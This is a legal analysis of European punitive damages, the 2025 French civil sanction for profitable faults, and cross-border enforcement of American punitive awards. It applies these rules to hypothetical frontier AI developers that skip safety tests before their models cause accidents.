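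The main empirical evidence comes from small aircraft in the United States, where Congress limited manufacturers' liability in the 1990s. Bertolini reports that accidents did not increase over the next twenty years, and infers that liability had not been keeping the aircraft safe. The research behind this, by Helland and Tabarrok in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), supports a narrower conclusion. The statute protected manufacturers only once an aircraft was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok found that accidents became less likely at that point, and attributed this to owners and pilots taking more care when they could no longer sue. This is good evidence about how people fly and maintain old planes, but weak evidence about how liability affects the design of new ones, for which manufacturers remained liable.

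Bertolini also compares the number of product liability cases in Europe and the United States. Claimants brought 798 cases in 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016, or about two a year in each country. Americans file tens of thousands a year under broadly similar rules, and European products are not safer by anything close to that margin. Bertolini concludes that the amount of litigation has little to do with safety, and attributes the gap partly to the higher damages and class actions that make American lawsuits worth bringing.

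But if as few injured Europeans sue as these figures suggest, many manufacturers of defective products probably never pay for the harm, even allowing for out-of-court settlements. Polinsky and Shavell would raise damages above the loss in that situation. Weak deterrence under European rules may therefore show only that compensation deters poorly when victims seldom claim it, and it cannot show that larger awards would also fail.

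Reputation, like liability, has a limited power to deter catastrophes. A firm worth $5 billion can lose no more than that, whether investors abandon it or a court orders it to pay damages. Safety regulation does not have this limit, because a regulator can act before the harm occurs. Bertolini agrees on this point with Ramakrishnan, who starts from American law and has more faith in liability.

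## Penalties that European civil law already allows

The compensation principle has exceptions. Since 1948, an Italian statute has let victims of defamation in the press claim a further sum on top of their damages. The court bases that sum on the gravity of the offence and the circulation of the newspaper. The statute was already in force in 2007, when Italy's highest civil court held that "the idea of punishment is alien to any award of civil damages", as translated in *The Enforcement of Foreign Decisions* (2018).

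Other European countries have similar rules. Some send the extra money to the state or a public fund, and others let the victim keep it. The amount may depend on the wrongdoer's profit or on how bad the conduct was, or it may be a fixed multiple of another sum.

### The French civil sanction

The newest and most far-reaching of these rules is Article 1254 of the French Civil Code, which the Journal officiel published in *LOI n° 2025-391 du 30 avril 2025* (2025). It lets a court impose a civil sanction on a business that deliberately broke its obligations for gain, and the victim does not receive the penalty.

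French lawyers call such a breach a *faute lucrative*, a profitable wrong. Suppose a phone company knowingly adds an unlawful €5 charge to the bills of a million customers. If a tenth of them claim their money back, the company refunds €500,000 and keeps €4.5 million.

*Litigation 2026*, a guide for practising lawyers by Pernot, Linais and Vitte, describes three earlier reform proposals, none of which became law. A 2005 draft proposed punitive damages, part of which the judge could give to the treasury. A 2008 draft would have let some victims of deliberate breaches claim the wrongdoer's profit, and a 2017 draft proposed a civil penalty.

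A 2023 French bill on group actions, in which an association sues on behalf of many people, again proposed a civil fine of up to 3% of annual turnover, according to Le Club des juristes (2024). The Senate deleted the fine in February 2024 (Sénat, *Proposition de loi relative au régime juridique des actions de groupe*), and the bill lapsed when the president dissolved the National Assembly that summer. Philippe Gosselin, one of the bill's two sponsors, then set out a plan to bring it back as an amendment in *Document faisant état de l'avancement des travaux* (Gosselin, 2024). He was by then rapporteur for a government bill to implement the EU's Representative Actions Directive, and France was already almost two years late in doing so.

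The civil sanction became law alongside a directive whose recitals advise against punitive damages. That advice is meant to prevent abusive lawsuits, but claimants have little reason to bring one when they won't receive the money from the sanction.

A court can consider the sanction once it has found someone liable for breaching a legal or contractual obligation connected with their professional activity. Pernot and colleagues read this as covering all such obligations, whatever their source. The Ministère de la Justice's *Circulaire du 1 août 2025* (2025), which guides courts and prosecutors, confirms that the lawsuit can be an individual claim or a group action.

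Only the public prosecutor can request the sanction in the ordinary courts, and only the government can request it in the administrative courts. Victims cannot ask for it, and the judge cannot impose it without a request. However, a judge who sees a suitable case can send the file to the prosecutor, who may then join the proceedings.

Pernot and colleagues expect prosecutors to ask for the sanction only in rare, high-profile trials, because they will not hear of most disputes and may lack time for the rest. But the justice ministry seems to want them to be more active. In 2025 it issued its first circular on civil justice policy, and Ministère de la Justice (2026) lists prosecutors' role in civil and commercial cases among the three pillars of that policy.

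The fault must meet two conditions. First, the business must have committed it deliberately to obtain an undue gain or saving. Carelessness does not qualify, even if it saved money, but the business need not have wanted to hurt anyone. Second, the fault must have harmed several people or companies in a similar situation, so a business that cheats a single customer out of €10 million does not face this sanction.

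The sanction must be proportionate to the gravity of the fault and to the wrongdoer's profit from it. It may not exceed twice that profit for an individual or five times for a company. If the court counts the whole €5 million as profit, the phone company could owe up to €25 million. Pernot and colleagues regard the sanction as punitive only above €5 million, because a sanction of that amount would only take back the gain.

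Pernot and colleagues describe two ways to measure the profit. A court can work from the firm's accounts for the period of the breach, or compare what the firm earned with what it would have earned by complying. The second method is more precise, but it requires the court to reconstruct a market in which the breach never happened. Either way, the judge must give special reasons for the decision.

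If the same conduct could also bring an administrative or criminal fine, the combined penalties may not exceed the highest of their legal maximums. This partly answers the objection about double punishment, at least for penalties within France.

The money goes to a fund for financing group actions, and businesses may not insure against the sanction. A ban on insurance keeps the whole burden on the wrongdoer, but it can also leave a penalty unpaid. Jan Lüttringhaus, a law professor in Hanover, made this point about punitive damages at a conference described in *Who's Afraid of Punitive Damages?* (Okur, 2024). Lüttringhaus added that an insured wrongdoer would still feel the penalty through higher premiums. Unpaid penalties are less of a problem with the French sanction, because a company can more often afford five times its profit from one breach than a penalty based on the harm.

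The sanction applies only to events after the law's publication on 2 May 2025, and no court appears to have imposed it yet. It is too early to read much into that. A&O Shearman's *French Class action reform* reports that claimants had brought nearly 40 group actions in the ten years before the reform, only two of which had led to a first-instance judgment on liability. According to the Ministère de la Justice circular, courts can already impose the sanction, but nobody can collect it until further legislation creates the fund. The fund does not seem to exist yet.

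### A developer that skips a safety test

Suppose the law requires a frontier developer to run a two-month safety test before it releases a new model. The test costs €10 million, and releasing the model two months early would bring in an extra €90 million of profit. The managers know the test is required but skip it. An AI agent built on the model then corrupts the records of 300 French clinics through a flaw the test would have found, and does €30 million of harm.

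If French law governs the claims and every clinic recovers its full loss, the developer is still €70 million better off than if it had obeyed the law. The civil sanction can reverse this result. The developer broke its obligation deliberately and for gain, and the clinics suffered similar harm. Its profit from the fault is €100 million, so the court could order it to pay up to €500 million on top of compensation. The managers' sincere belief that the model was safe would not be a defence, because they still intended the breach.

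A manager who earned a €1 million bonus for the early release could owe up to €2 million, but only if the court held that manager personally liable as well. Pernot and colleagues think the sanction can deter only if it reaches individuals, because they are the ones who decide to break the rules. That seems too strong, because managers also answer to shareholders, who would lose the €500 million.

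Suppose instead that the developer ran the test but an engineer misread the results. The clinics suffer the same harm, but the developer owes only the €30 million, even if the mistake was gross. This is a large gap for AI, where developers may often cause accidents by misjudging a model they did test. Managers might also benefit from not finding out exactly what the law requires, unless courts infer intent from such ignorance.

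The sanction may also fail to deter the managers who skip the test deliberately, because the gain of €100 million is certain and the penalty is not. If *q* is the chance that a court imposes the sanction, the most they can expect to pay is *q* × €500 million, which exceeds the gain only if *q* is above 20%. This threshold is the same for any gain *G*, since the maximum expected penalty is *5qG*. Adding the €30 million of compensation lowers the threshold in this example only to about 19%. For an individual, whose ceiling is twice the profit, the threshold is 50% before compensation.

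A one in five chance of paying is plausible for the phone company, which harms its customers every time it overcharges them, but most skipped tests harm nobody. If one untested release in fifty goes wrong, *q* is at most 2%, even if prosecutors pursue every case. The expected sanction is then at most €10 million, and skipping the test remains very profitable.

The ceiling also does not depend on how much worse the accident could have been. Suppose skipping the test added a 0.5% risk of a disaster that would do €200 billion of harm. The expected harm would be €1 billion, twice the maximum sanction. A judge could treat the fault as more serious because of this danger, but could not impose a sanction above €500 million.

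The ceiling falls further when the gain is small, and Pernot and colleagues warn that a breach may endanger other people without earning much. If the developer had gained only the €10 million it saved on the test, the court could order it to pay no more than €50 million. The 2023 bill would have worked better here, because its limit of 3% of turnover would have allowed a fine of €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, however little the company gained.

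If the clinics had stopped the agent before it damaged anything, the sanction would not apply to the near miss, because the breach would have had no victims. The hospital that loses its computers for an afternoon is a single victim, so the sanction would be available only if the shutdown also harmed several others in a similar situation, such as patients whose treatment it delayed.

### Smaller penalties paid to the state

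Various French codes provided for civil fines long before article 1254. Vanleenhove and De Bruyne (2018), in *Redefining the Public Policy Exception in the Context of Punitive Damages*, give examples ranging from a fine of €3–€30 for an official who mishandles civil records to one of €2 million, at the time, for certain anti-competitive practices. Civil courts impose these fines separately from compensation, and the money goes to the treasury.

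Italy created a more systematic set of civil penalties in 2016, when it stopped treating several minor offences as crimes, including insults, simple damage to property and the forgery of private documents. Victims now sue in the civil courts. If the act was intentional and the victim wins damages, the judge also imposes a penalty of €100 to €12,000, which goes to a public fund.

These sums are far too small to influence an AI developer. But the Italian procedure avoids a weakness of the French one, because the judge who hears the victim's claim also decides on the penalty, without waiting for a prosecutor.

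### Extra awards that the victim keeps

English claimants keep any exemplary damages they are awarded, but courts can seldom award them. In *Rookes v Barnard* (1964), the House of Lords confined them to three categories: oppressive, arbitrary or unconstitutional acts by servants of the government; conduct that the defendant calculated would earn more than the compensation payable; and cases where a statute expressly authorises them.

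The category for calculated profit covers much of the same conduct as the French *faute lucrative*, but it has no fixed ceiling and does not require several victims. In 1972 the House of Lords used this category to uphold £25,000 in exemplary damages against the publisher of a libellous book about a wartime convoy.

The developer that skipped the test seems to fit this category if its managers expected to earn more from the early release than they would pay in damages. But its victims would probably sue in negligence. Rachel Mulheron, a London law professor, told the conference described by Okur that exemplary damages are not readily available for negligence. English courts award them for torts such as defamation and trespass to the person, and Parliament has excluded them from some other areas of law.

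Irish courts have generally not limited exemplary damages to the English categories. In *Conway v Irish National Teachers' Organisation* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld £1,500 in exemplary damages against a union that had deliberately deprived a child of schooling during a dispute, in breach of the child's constitutional right to primary education. Vanleenhove and De Bruyne list the parts of the EU that provided for such damages in 2018. Of these, only Ireland and Cyprus are still in the EU now that the United Kingdom has left.

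German courts have raised awards for breaches of privacy without calling them punitive. Two magazines published an invented interview with Princess Caroline of Monaco, and the lower courts awarded her DM 30,000. In 1994 the Federal Court of Justice held that this was too little. It reasoned that the publisher had deliberately invaded her privacy to sell more copies, so the award had to be a real deterrent and take the profit into account, though it did not have to absorb all of it. The Hamburg court of appeal then awarded DM 180,000. The judge who presided over the 1994 case later said that such damages should be painful for the publisher.

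Copyright owners in some countries can claim a multiple of the licence fee. An infringer who only has to pay the ordinary fee when caught has no financial reason to ask for a licence first. Polish law let owners claim twice the fee without proving their loss, and a cable television company challenged this as contrary to the EU directive on enforcing intellectual property rights. In C-367/15 (2017), the Court of Justice upheld the Polish rule. It reasoned that the ordinary fee may not cover the owner's whole loss, such as the cost of tracing the infringement, so a double fee is not necessarily punitive. The Court did not decide whether the directive would allow clearly punitive damages.

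A Spanish rule on workplace injuries comes closest to a penalty for poor safety. If a worker is injured because an employer lacked compulsory safety devices or ignored safety measures, the worker's social security benefits rise by 30% to 50%, depending on how serious the employer's fault was. The employer pays the increase and may not insure against it. On a monthly benefit of €1,200, the increase is €360 to €600. According to Vanleenhove and De Bruyne, the Spanish Supreme Court confirmed in 2009 that the increase is meant to punish and deter.

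Unlike the French sanction, the Spanish surcharge can apply to an employer who was merely careless. But its size depends on the injured worker's benefits, so an employer who endangered a thousand workers and injured one pays no more than an employer who endangered only the worker who was injured.

### Is punishment foreign to European private law?

Vanleenhove and De Bruyne use examples like these to argue that European courts can no longer treat punishment as foreign to private law. They think a legal system that punishes through its own civil courts would be hypocritical to reject foreign punitive damages on principle, so courts should object only to excessive amounts. The domestic rules don't have to copy American punitive damages exactly, as long as they pursue the same aims. Buyuksagis, Ebert and colleagues, in *Punitive Damages in Europe*, also find punitive features in several continental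 systems, especially in awards for moral harm and for breaches of privacy and intellectual property rights.

Across the EU, a business that pays another business late owes interest of at least eight percentage points above the European Central Bank's reference rate. In Germany in 2012, that meant up to 9%, while business loans cost 3.4% on average. Vanleenhove and De Bruyne treat the 5.6-point difference as punitive, because the creditor could have borrowed the missing money for much less. This is probably their weakest example, since a small supplier with poor credit might have paid far more than the average rate.

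At the conference described by Okur, the German scholar Lukas Rademacher replied that awards for pain, suffering and breaches of personality rights still serve a partly compensatory aim, even when they do not match an actual loss, because they give the victim satisfaction and help restore the right that the wrongdoer infringed. Johannes Ungerer added that their link to compensation still limits these awards, so Germany applies no double standard when it rejects foreign punitive damages. Their argument is hard to reconcile with the Princess Caroline case. Her injury was the same before and after the appeal, but the award grew sixfold, mainly because the court wanted to deter publishers.

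One could also reply more broadly that every exception is narrow, statutory, and limited to people who acted deliberately or for profit. Readers can check this claim against the table.

| Rule | Who receives the extra money | What sets the amount | Based on statute? | Deliberate wrong or profit motive needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French civil sanction | Public fund | Gravity and profit, up to 2 or 5 times the profit | Yes | Yes |
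| Italian civil penalties | Public fund | Gravity, up to €12,000 | Yes | Yes |
| English exemplary damages for calculated profit | Victim | What the court thinks necessary to punish | No | Yes |
| German privacy awards | Victim | Gravity, with profit as one factor | No | No, but both raise the award |
| Polish double licence fee | Copyright owner | Twice the normal fee | Yes | No |
| Spanish safety surcharge | Injured worker | 30% to 50% of benefits | Yes | No |
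| EU interest on late payments | Creditor | Reference rate plus at least 8 points | Yes | No |

The claim is wrong on two of its three points. Judges created the English and German awards, and the last three rules in the table can apply to someone who neither intended a wrong nor sought to profit from one. But the exceptions are indeed narrow. Apart from the French sanction, each continental rule covers a particular kind of wrong, and most tie the extra payment to a figure a court can check, such as a profit, a fee or a benefit.

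Vanleenhove and De Bruyne are therefore right that European private law sometimes punishes, but this gives only limited support to damages for AI risk. The French sanction shows that a civil-law country will accept a large penalty for deliberate wrongs, with a ceiling based on the wrongdoer's gain. To set a penalty for a catastrophe that never happened, a court would have to estimate the disaster's probability and size, which none of these rules requires.

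## How European courts treat punitive damages under foreign law and in foreign judgments

A European court may have to decide a tort claim under the law of a country that allows punitive damages, or a claimant who has already won them in a foreign court may ask it to enforce the judgment. The Rome II Regulation determines which country's law a court in the EU applies to a tort claim, while separate rules govern the enforcement of foreign judgments.

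Even specialists sometimes confuse applying foreign law with enforcing a foreign judgment. *The Enforcement of Foreign Decisions Concerning Punitive Damages* (Pozzo, Cannarsa and colleagues, 2018) cites recital 32 of Rome II, in its chapter on France, as a reason why courts could refuse to enforce American awards. But that recital covers only "the application of a provision of the law designated by this Regulation", which means a court's own use of foreign law to decide a case. It doesn't cover a French court enforcing a Californian judgment, because the Californian court has already applied the law.

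### Which country's law applies

Under article 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II, a court normally applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where the defendant acted. Suppose a developer in San Francisco releases a model, and an AI agent built on it shuts down a hospital's computers in Lyon. If the hospital sues in France, French law governs its claim, even though the developer made every decision about the model's safety in California.

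Article 5 has a special rule for products, which probably covers AI models now that EU product liability law treats software as a product. The court first applies the law of the country where the injured person lives, if the product was on the market there. A patient who lives in Lyon and is injured during the shutdown therefore also claims under French law. The developer can avoid this rule if it could not reasonably have foreseen that its model, or a similar one, would be on sale in France, but a company that sells access to its model worldwide could hardly argue that.

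Under article 15, the same law also governs the remedy and the assessment of damages, so the patient cannot combine French liability rules with a Californian claim for punitive damages. Most people who are injured in the EU and sue there therefore have no claim to punitive damages, and their court never has to decide whether such damages offend its public policy.

There are exceptions. A patient injured in Ireland can claim exemplary damages under Irish law. If the developer and the victim are based in the same country, the court applies that country's law, and Rome II treats each US state as a separate country for this purpose. A Californian tourist hurt in Lyon by a Californian company's model would therefore claim under Californian law. A Texan tourist hurt by the same model would have to rely on article 5, which applies Texan law if the developer sold the model in Texas.

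Article 7, the exception that could matter most for an AI disaster, lets victims of environmental damage choose the law of the country where the event that caused it took place. Suppose an AI agent opens the valves of a French chemical plant and poisons a river. The victims would argue that the event was the release of the model in California, and the developer would argue that it was the agent's action at the plant. If the victims won that argument, a French court would have to consider punitive damages under Californian law.

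### How the drafters weakened the public policy rule

The European Commission originally wanted Rome II to exclude punitive damages as contrary to a "Community public policy" that would have applied equally in every member state, according to Conflict of Laws' *Conference on punitive damages at Vienna* (2008). Ungerer's *German Law's Dilemma with Punitive Damages* reports that the United Kingdom objected because it feared that courts elsewhere in Europe would refuse to award English exemplary damages when they applied English law.

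The final articles do not mention punitive damages. Article 26 lets a court refuse to apply a foreign rule only if the result would be manifestly incompatible with the public policy of the court's own country. Under Recital 32, a court may regard punitive damages "of an excessive nature" as contrary to that policy, depending on the circumstances and its own legal order. The Commission's approach would have excluded even a small punitive award, whereas under the final text the amount matters and member states can reach different conclusions.

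Ungerer thinks German courts may interpret article 26 in line with a German provision on foreign tort law. That provision rejects claims that go well beyond adequate compensation or obviously serve another purpose. It applies directly only to claims outside Rome II, such as those for breaches of privacy. The recital's reference to each country's legal order gives the argument some support, but a small punitive award hardly seems "excessive" merely because it does not compensate.

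Pozzo and colleagues report conflicting decisions by Dutch lower courts. In 2004 a court in The Hague refused to impose punitive damages on a defendant who had already received a prison sentence for the same conduct. In February 2012 a court in Utrecht held that excessive punitive damages violate public policy. Four months later an Amsterdam court ordered Dutch defendants to pay American claimants €5,000 in punitive damages, reasoning that a remedy does not violate public policy just because Dutch law lacks it. Lutzi (2026), in *Dashed Hopes and Good Intentions*, describes the Amsterdam decision as the enforcement of a foreign award, so it is uncertain whether the court awarded the damages itself or enforced a foreign judgment.

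A Spanish case shows how a European court might handle punitive damages for a failure of technology. In 2002 a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona crashed near Lake Constance after a mid-air collision. A lawsuit in Barcelona sought punitive damages from the American companies behind the collision-avoidance system. The court found that a defect in the user manual had contributed to the pilots' error. It considered punitive damages under the laws of Arizona and New Jersey but did not award them, because the companies had neither intended harm nor been deliberately indifferent to people's lives.

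The court did not rely on public policy, and the Spanish Supreme Court upheld its decision. The crash happened before Rome II applied, but the same reasoning would apply under Rome II. A developer that misread the results of a safety test would have a good defence to punitive damages even if a European court applied American law.

### Which rules govern enforcement

A claimant who already has a judgment needs a court's help only to seize assets in that court's country. The rules for enforcing the judgment depend on where it was issued.

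| Origin of the judgment | Rules that apply | When a court may refuse the punitive part |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National law of the country where the claimant seeks enforcement | When it violates that country's public policy |
| Another EU member state | Brussels I bis Regulation | When it is manifestly contrary to public policy |
| A non-EU country in the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention | The Convention | When it does not compensate for actual loss |

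EU member states apply their national law to American judgments because neither they nor the EU have a treaty in force with the United States that covers such judgments. The United States has signed the Hague Judgments Convention but has not ratified it. The United Kingdom has belonged to the Convention since July 2025, so English judgments in newer cases can fall under it.

Article 10 of the Convention lets a court refuse enforcement "if, and to the extent that" a judgment awards damages, including exemplary or punitive damages, that do not compensate for actual loss or harm. Refusal is optional, so countries that accept punitive damages can still enforce them. According to Marko Jovanović, as summarised by Lutzi, the drafters considered a general public policy exception unsuitable as the only ground for refusing such awards, and they wanted courts that rejected the punitive part of a judgment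 to enforce the rest.

A court asked to enforce a foreign judgment may not retry the case or refuse enforcement just because it would have reached a different result. It may refuse on grounds of public policy, which includes only the most basic principles of its legal system. A French judge could never award Californian punitive damages under French law, but that alone does not make enforcing them contrary to French public policy. National courts disagree mainly about whether limiting damages to compensation is one of those basic principles.

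### Germany refuses the punitive part

The leading German case began in California, where a court in Stockton ordered a man who had sexually abused a child to pay $750,260. Of this, $350,260 was for medical treatment, placement, pain and suffering, and $400,000 was punitive damages. The man, a German and American citizen, moved to Germany during the proceedings, and the victim then tried to enforce the judgment there.

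Three German courts disagreed about how much of the judgment to enforce. The regional court in Düsseldorf allowed enforcement in full. On appeal, the higher regional court reduced the total to $275,325, including $55,065 in punitive damages. In June 1992 the Federal Court of Justice allowed the whole $350,260 in compensation but none of the punitive damages (BGHZ 118, 312).

The Federal Court held that punishment belongs to the state and its criminal courts, and that private claimants should not profit from acting as prosecutors. It also argued that punitive damages expose defendants to liability they can neither calculate nor insure. But in the book that Lutzi introduces, Jan Lüttringhaus shows that insurers can calculate and cover this liability.

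The court also argued that enforcing American punitive damages would be unfair to German victims, because a foreign claimant could take much more from assets in Germany than a German victim who had suffered a greater loss. This matters little when the defendant can pay everyone, but it becomes a serious concern after a disaster that bankrupts the defendant, because punitive damages paid to one victim then reduce the compensation left for others.

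The Federal Court did accept that a German court may enforce an award labelled "punitive" to the extent that it covers real losses the rest of the judgment left out, such as the cost of the lawsuit. In Pozzo and colleagues' German chapter, André Janssen reads the decision as also allowing enforcement of awards that strip a wrongdoer of profits. On that reading, a German court might enforce part of an American award against a developer that had skipped a safety test to release its model early, if the judgment showed that this part took away the profit from the early release.

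The Federal Court has not had to reconsider its 1992 decision, partly because claimants have adapted to it. One woman who had won $1 million in punitive damages in Wisconsin asked the German courts to enforce only her compensation. Pozzo and colleagues thought in 2018 that Germany might eventually follow more flexible countries. Lutzi now considers this unlikely because the decision still has support among German scholars. A Dutch appeal court similarly found in 2021 that an American punitive award was incompatible with the basic nature of Dutch liability law.

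### Spain and France examine the amount

The Spanish Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Miller Import* (2001). A Houston court had found that a Spanish company, Alabastres Alfredo, had infringed intellectual property rights, and its judgment included damages meant to punish and deter. The company argued that Spanish law has no punitive damages, but the Supreme Court enforced the judgment, including the punitive part.

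The Court observed that Spanish law does not separate punishment from compensation as neatly as the company claimed. It is often hard to tell how much of an award for moral harm is compensation and how much is a sanction. The Court also saw civil penalties as useful because they let a country rely less on criminal law. It found this award proportionate because the infringement was deliberate and serious. The award was also based on legislation and protected rights that Spain protects too.

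The decision gives little guidance on larger awards. According to Lutzi's summary of work by Marta Requejo Isidro, the Court did not say what an award must be proportionate to, or what should happen to a disproportionate one. The only later decision on the subject, from Barcelona in 2019, adds little.

France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, set out a similar principle in *Fountaine Pajot* (2010), but the claimants lost. A French boatbuilder had sold an American couple a catamaran without telling them that a storm had damaged it. A Californian court awarded them about $1.39 million in compensation, $402,000 in legal fees and $1.46 million in punitive damages. The Cour de cassation held that punitive damages are not in themselves contrary to French public policy, but are contrary to it when the amount is disproportionate to the harm and to the defendant's breach. It found this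 award disproportionate.

The French courts refused to enforce any part of the judgment. A German court would probably have enforced the couple's compensation, so they did worse under France's flexible principle than they would have done under Germany's strict one. Ungerer criticises the French result as itself disproportionate. Some commentators explain it by noting that the couple had not asked for partial enforcement, but Ungerer replies that a court can always grant less than a claimant requests.

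The punitive part of this award was only about 5% larger than the compensation, which is modest by American standards. If French courts consider that excessive, they will enforce few American punitive awards. The new French civil sanction might change this. Michel Cannarsa predicted in 2018 that a penalty of this kind would make it easier to enforce foreign punitive damages in France.

### Italy's tests

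Italy's highest court, the Corte di Cassazione, used to refuse to enforce even awards that might have been purely compensatory. In one case, a 15-year-old boy died in a traffic accident in Alabama when the buckle of his Italian-made helmet failed. An Alabama court awarded his mother, Judy Glebosky, $1 million from the manufacturer without breaking the sum down. The Italian courts classified the award as punitive, and in 2007 the highest court refused to enforce any of it. In 2012 it also refused to enforce any of a Massachusetts court's $8 million award to an injured worker, although that judgment did not mention punitive damages.

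The court reversed its position in 2017, in judgment no. 16601, which also concerned a helmet. Charles Duffy had suffered brain injuries in a motocross race in the United States, and NOSA, the American company that sold the helmet, settled with him for $1 million. Florida courts ordered the Italian manufacturer, AXO, to reimburse NOSA. AXO opposed enforcement in Italy, arguing that the settlement covered every claim Duffy had made, including one for punitive damages.

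AXO lost because the Florida courts had not awarded any punitive damages. The Italian court still used a procedure that lets it rule on an important legal question even when the answer will not change the result, and held that punitive damages are not inherently incompatible with Italian law. It pointed to Italian statutes that already use civil liability to punish and deter.

A foreign punitive award must still meet several conditions:

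- **Statutory basis:** the foreign law must specify the kinds of case in which courts may award punitive damages. Italian lawyers call this typicality.
- **Foreseeability:** that law must also set some limit on the amount.
- **Proportionality:** the punitive damages must be in proportion to the compensation and to the defendant's conduct.

The first two conditions come mainly from the Italian constitution, under which only a law can oblige people to pay money or subject them to punishment. They answer the objection that punitive damages let a court punish people without warning. An award under California's general statute on punitive damages, which requires malice, oppression or fraud, would seem to have a sufficient statutory basis. But the statute sets no maximum, so whether the award is foreseeable depends on whether Italian courts accept the US Supreme Court's constitutional limits as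 a substitute. The 2017 judgment cites those limits with approval, which suggests that they might.

The Corte di Cassazione first applied these conditions to a large award in judgment no. 31244 of 30 November 2025. Benini's *The Italian Supreme Court on the Recognition of Foreign Judgments* discusses the case. Two Californian film companies accused two Italians of fraudulently transferring company assets. A bankruptcy court in California ordered the Italians to pay $6 million for the assets, $12 million more under a statute that triples damages for receiving stolen property, and nearly $3 million in interest. The companies assigned their claims to an Italian firm, which sought enforcement in Italy.

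The Italian court allowed enforcement in full. The Californian statute specifies when a victim can claim triple damages and fixes the multiple, so the defendants could have foreseen both the penalty and its size. When they also argued that the award was disproportionate, the court answered that the Californian legislature had already considered proportionality in setting the multiple.

Benini objects that this answer skips the proportionality test. The 2017 judgment requires Italian judges to compare the punitive damages with the compensation and with the conduct, and the 2025 court made neither comparison. If proportionality is part of Italian public policy, judges should decide whether $12 million in punitive damages on top of $6 million in compensation is acceptable by Italian standards, rather than by those of California's legislature.

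This criticism is convincing. If a foreign legislature's approval were enough, any award that a statute fixed precisely would be proportionate, even if the statute multiplied damages by 50, and the third test would add nothing to the first two. The award might well have passed a proper proportionality test, since the defendants had committed fraud and the punitive part was only twice the compensation. But Italian courts still have no guidance on what ratio is too high.

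Even a proper test would be hard to apply to some American judgments, because juries often give no detailed reasons and an Italian judge may not know how badly the defendant behaved. Benini would limit the judge to facts that appear in the foreign judgment, because new evidence would turn enforcement into an appeal. A claimant who expects to collect from assets in Europe therefore has good reason to ask the American court for written findings and a separate figure for each kind of damages. Such a breakdown might have given Glebosky's $1 million a better chance of enforcement.

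The Spanish and Italian courts both enforced extra damages based on a specific statute. The French court refused punitive damages roughly equal to the compensation, while the Italian court accepted twice the compensation. The statutory basis may therefore matter more in practice than the ratio, though there are too few cases to be sure. None of the four supreme courts appears to have enforced a large award set at a jury's discretion.

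### Real Madrid and the press

EU countries rely more on mutual trust when enforcing each other's judgments, and until recently there was reason to think that their courts would rarely refuse enforcement on public policy grounds. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gave national courts more room to refuse in October 2024, in a dispute between Real Madrid and the French newspaper *Le Monde* (C-633/22).

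In 2006, *Le Monde* published an article linking Real Madrid to the organiser of a doping network in cycling. A Spanish court found the article defamatory and ordered the publisher and the journalist to pay €300,000 to the club and €30,000 to a member of its medical team, according to MediaLaws' *Real Madrid Club de Fútbol*. The Paris Court of Appeal refused to enforce the judgment because such large awards could deter the press from reporting. The Cour de cassation then asked the CJEU whether EU law allowed this refusal.

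The CJEU held that a court must refuse to enforce a judgment if doing so would manifestly violate the freedom of the press. According to the court's press release (CJEU 2024), this happens when the damages are manifestly disproportionate to the harm to reputation and risk deterring similar reporting in the country of enforcement. National courts should also consider how serious the fault was and what the defendants can afford. The case arose under the predecessor of Brussels I bis, which had a very similar public policy exception.

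No Spanish court had called these damages punitive, so a judgment can fail the test even if its damages are described as purely compensatory. It is less clear whether the test applies beyond the press. The law firm Peterka & Partners argues that it should, because excessive damages can also infringe other fundamental rights, especially the right to property. A developer facing a large Irish award of exemplary damages might use this argument in France or Germany.

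One difficulty with this argument is that the CJEU objected to the Spanish award because it could discourage journalism, which EU law protects. An award that discourages a developer from releasing an unsafe model does not interfere with a comparable freedom, and that deterrence may be desirable. The right to property could still protect the developer from an extreme award, but a court would need a reason other than its deterrent effect to call it excessive.

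### May a court reduce an award?

A court that finds a punitive award too large could enforce only the compensation, or it could also enforce the punitive part, reduced to an acceptable amount. Suppose an Italian court decided that punitive damages may not exceed the compensation. For the film companies' judgment, leaving aside interest, the first approach would give the claimant $6 million and the second would give $12 million.

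In the Real Madrid case, the CJEU seems to have chosen to reduce the award, holding that a court should refuse only the manifestly disproportionate part. The Düsseldorf appeal court had done something similar in the Californian abuse case, before the Federal Court refused the punitive damages altogether.

Benini doubts that reducing punitive damages is compatible with the ban on retrying foreign cases. A court that cuts $12 million to $6 million replaces the foreign court's figure with its own. Verfassungsblog's *Fundamental Rights Score a Goal* (2024) also reads the Real Madrid ruling as allowing courts to review the substance of foreign judgments, though it presents this as a way to protect fundamental rights. Benini finds some support in the Hague Convention, which requires courts to enforce the separable parts of a judgment. On this reading, a court should enforce the compensation and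 reject all the punitive damages. If it cannot separate them, it should reject the entire judgment.

But rejecting the whole punitive part departs further from the foreign judgment than reducing it does. Both approaches require the court to decide whether the award is too high, but a court that reduces it must also find the highest acceptable figure. That is hard when no European country has settled on a ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, but it concerns the difficulty of the task more than respect for the foreign court.

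Reducing excessive punitive awards also avoids a sharp drop in what the claimant receives. If courts enforced punitive awards up to the amount of compensation but rejected larger ones entirely, a claimant with $6 million in compensation could collect $12 million in total with a punitive award of $6 million, but only $6 million with one of $6.1 million. The defendant would then be better off with the larger award.

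### What this means for frontier developers

Most frontier developers keep most of their assets in the United States, where these European rules do not protect them. A claimant who wins punitive damages against a Californian company can collect from its bank accounts and data centres there. A European victim may also be able to sue in California, though American courts may dismiss a case if a foreign court is much better placed to hear it. American courts follow their own rules on which law applies.

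German courts let American claimants serve punitive damages claims on defendants in Germany, and the Federal Constitutional Court approved this practice in 1994 and again in 2013. As Ungerer explains, the lower courts reasoned that they could not protect a defendant's American assets, because an American judgment would be enforceable against those in any case. They left for later the question of whether the judgment could also be enforced against assets in Germany.

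Suppose a California court awards $100 million in compensation and $400 million in punitive damages. An American developer with $20 billion in assets at home pays the full $500 million, and no European court is involved. If the developer is European, with $50 million in assets in the United States and $1 billion at home, the claimant can collect only $50 million without a European court's help.

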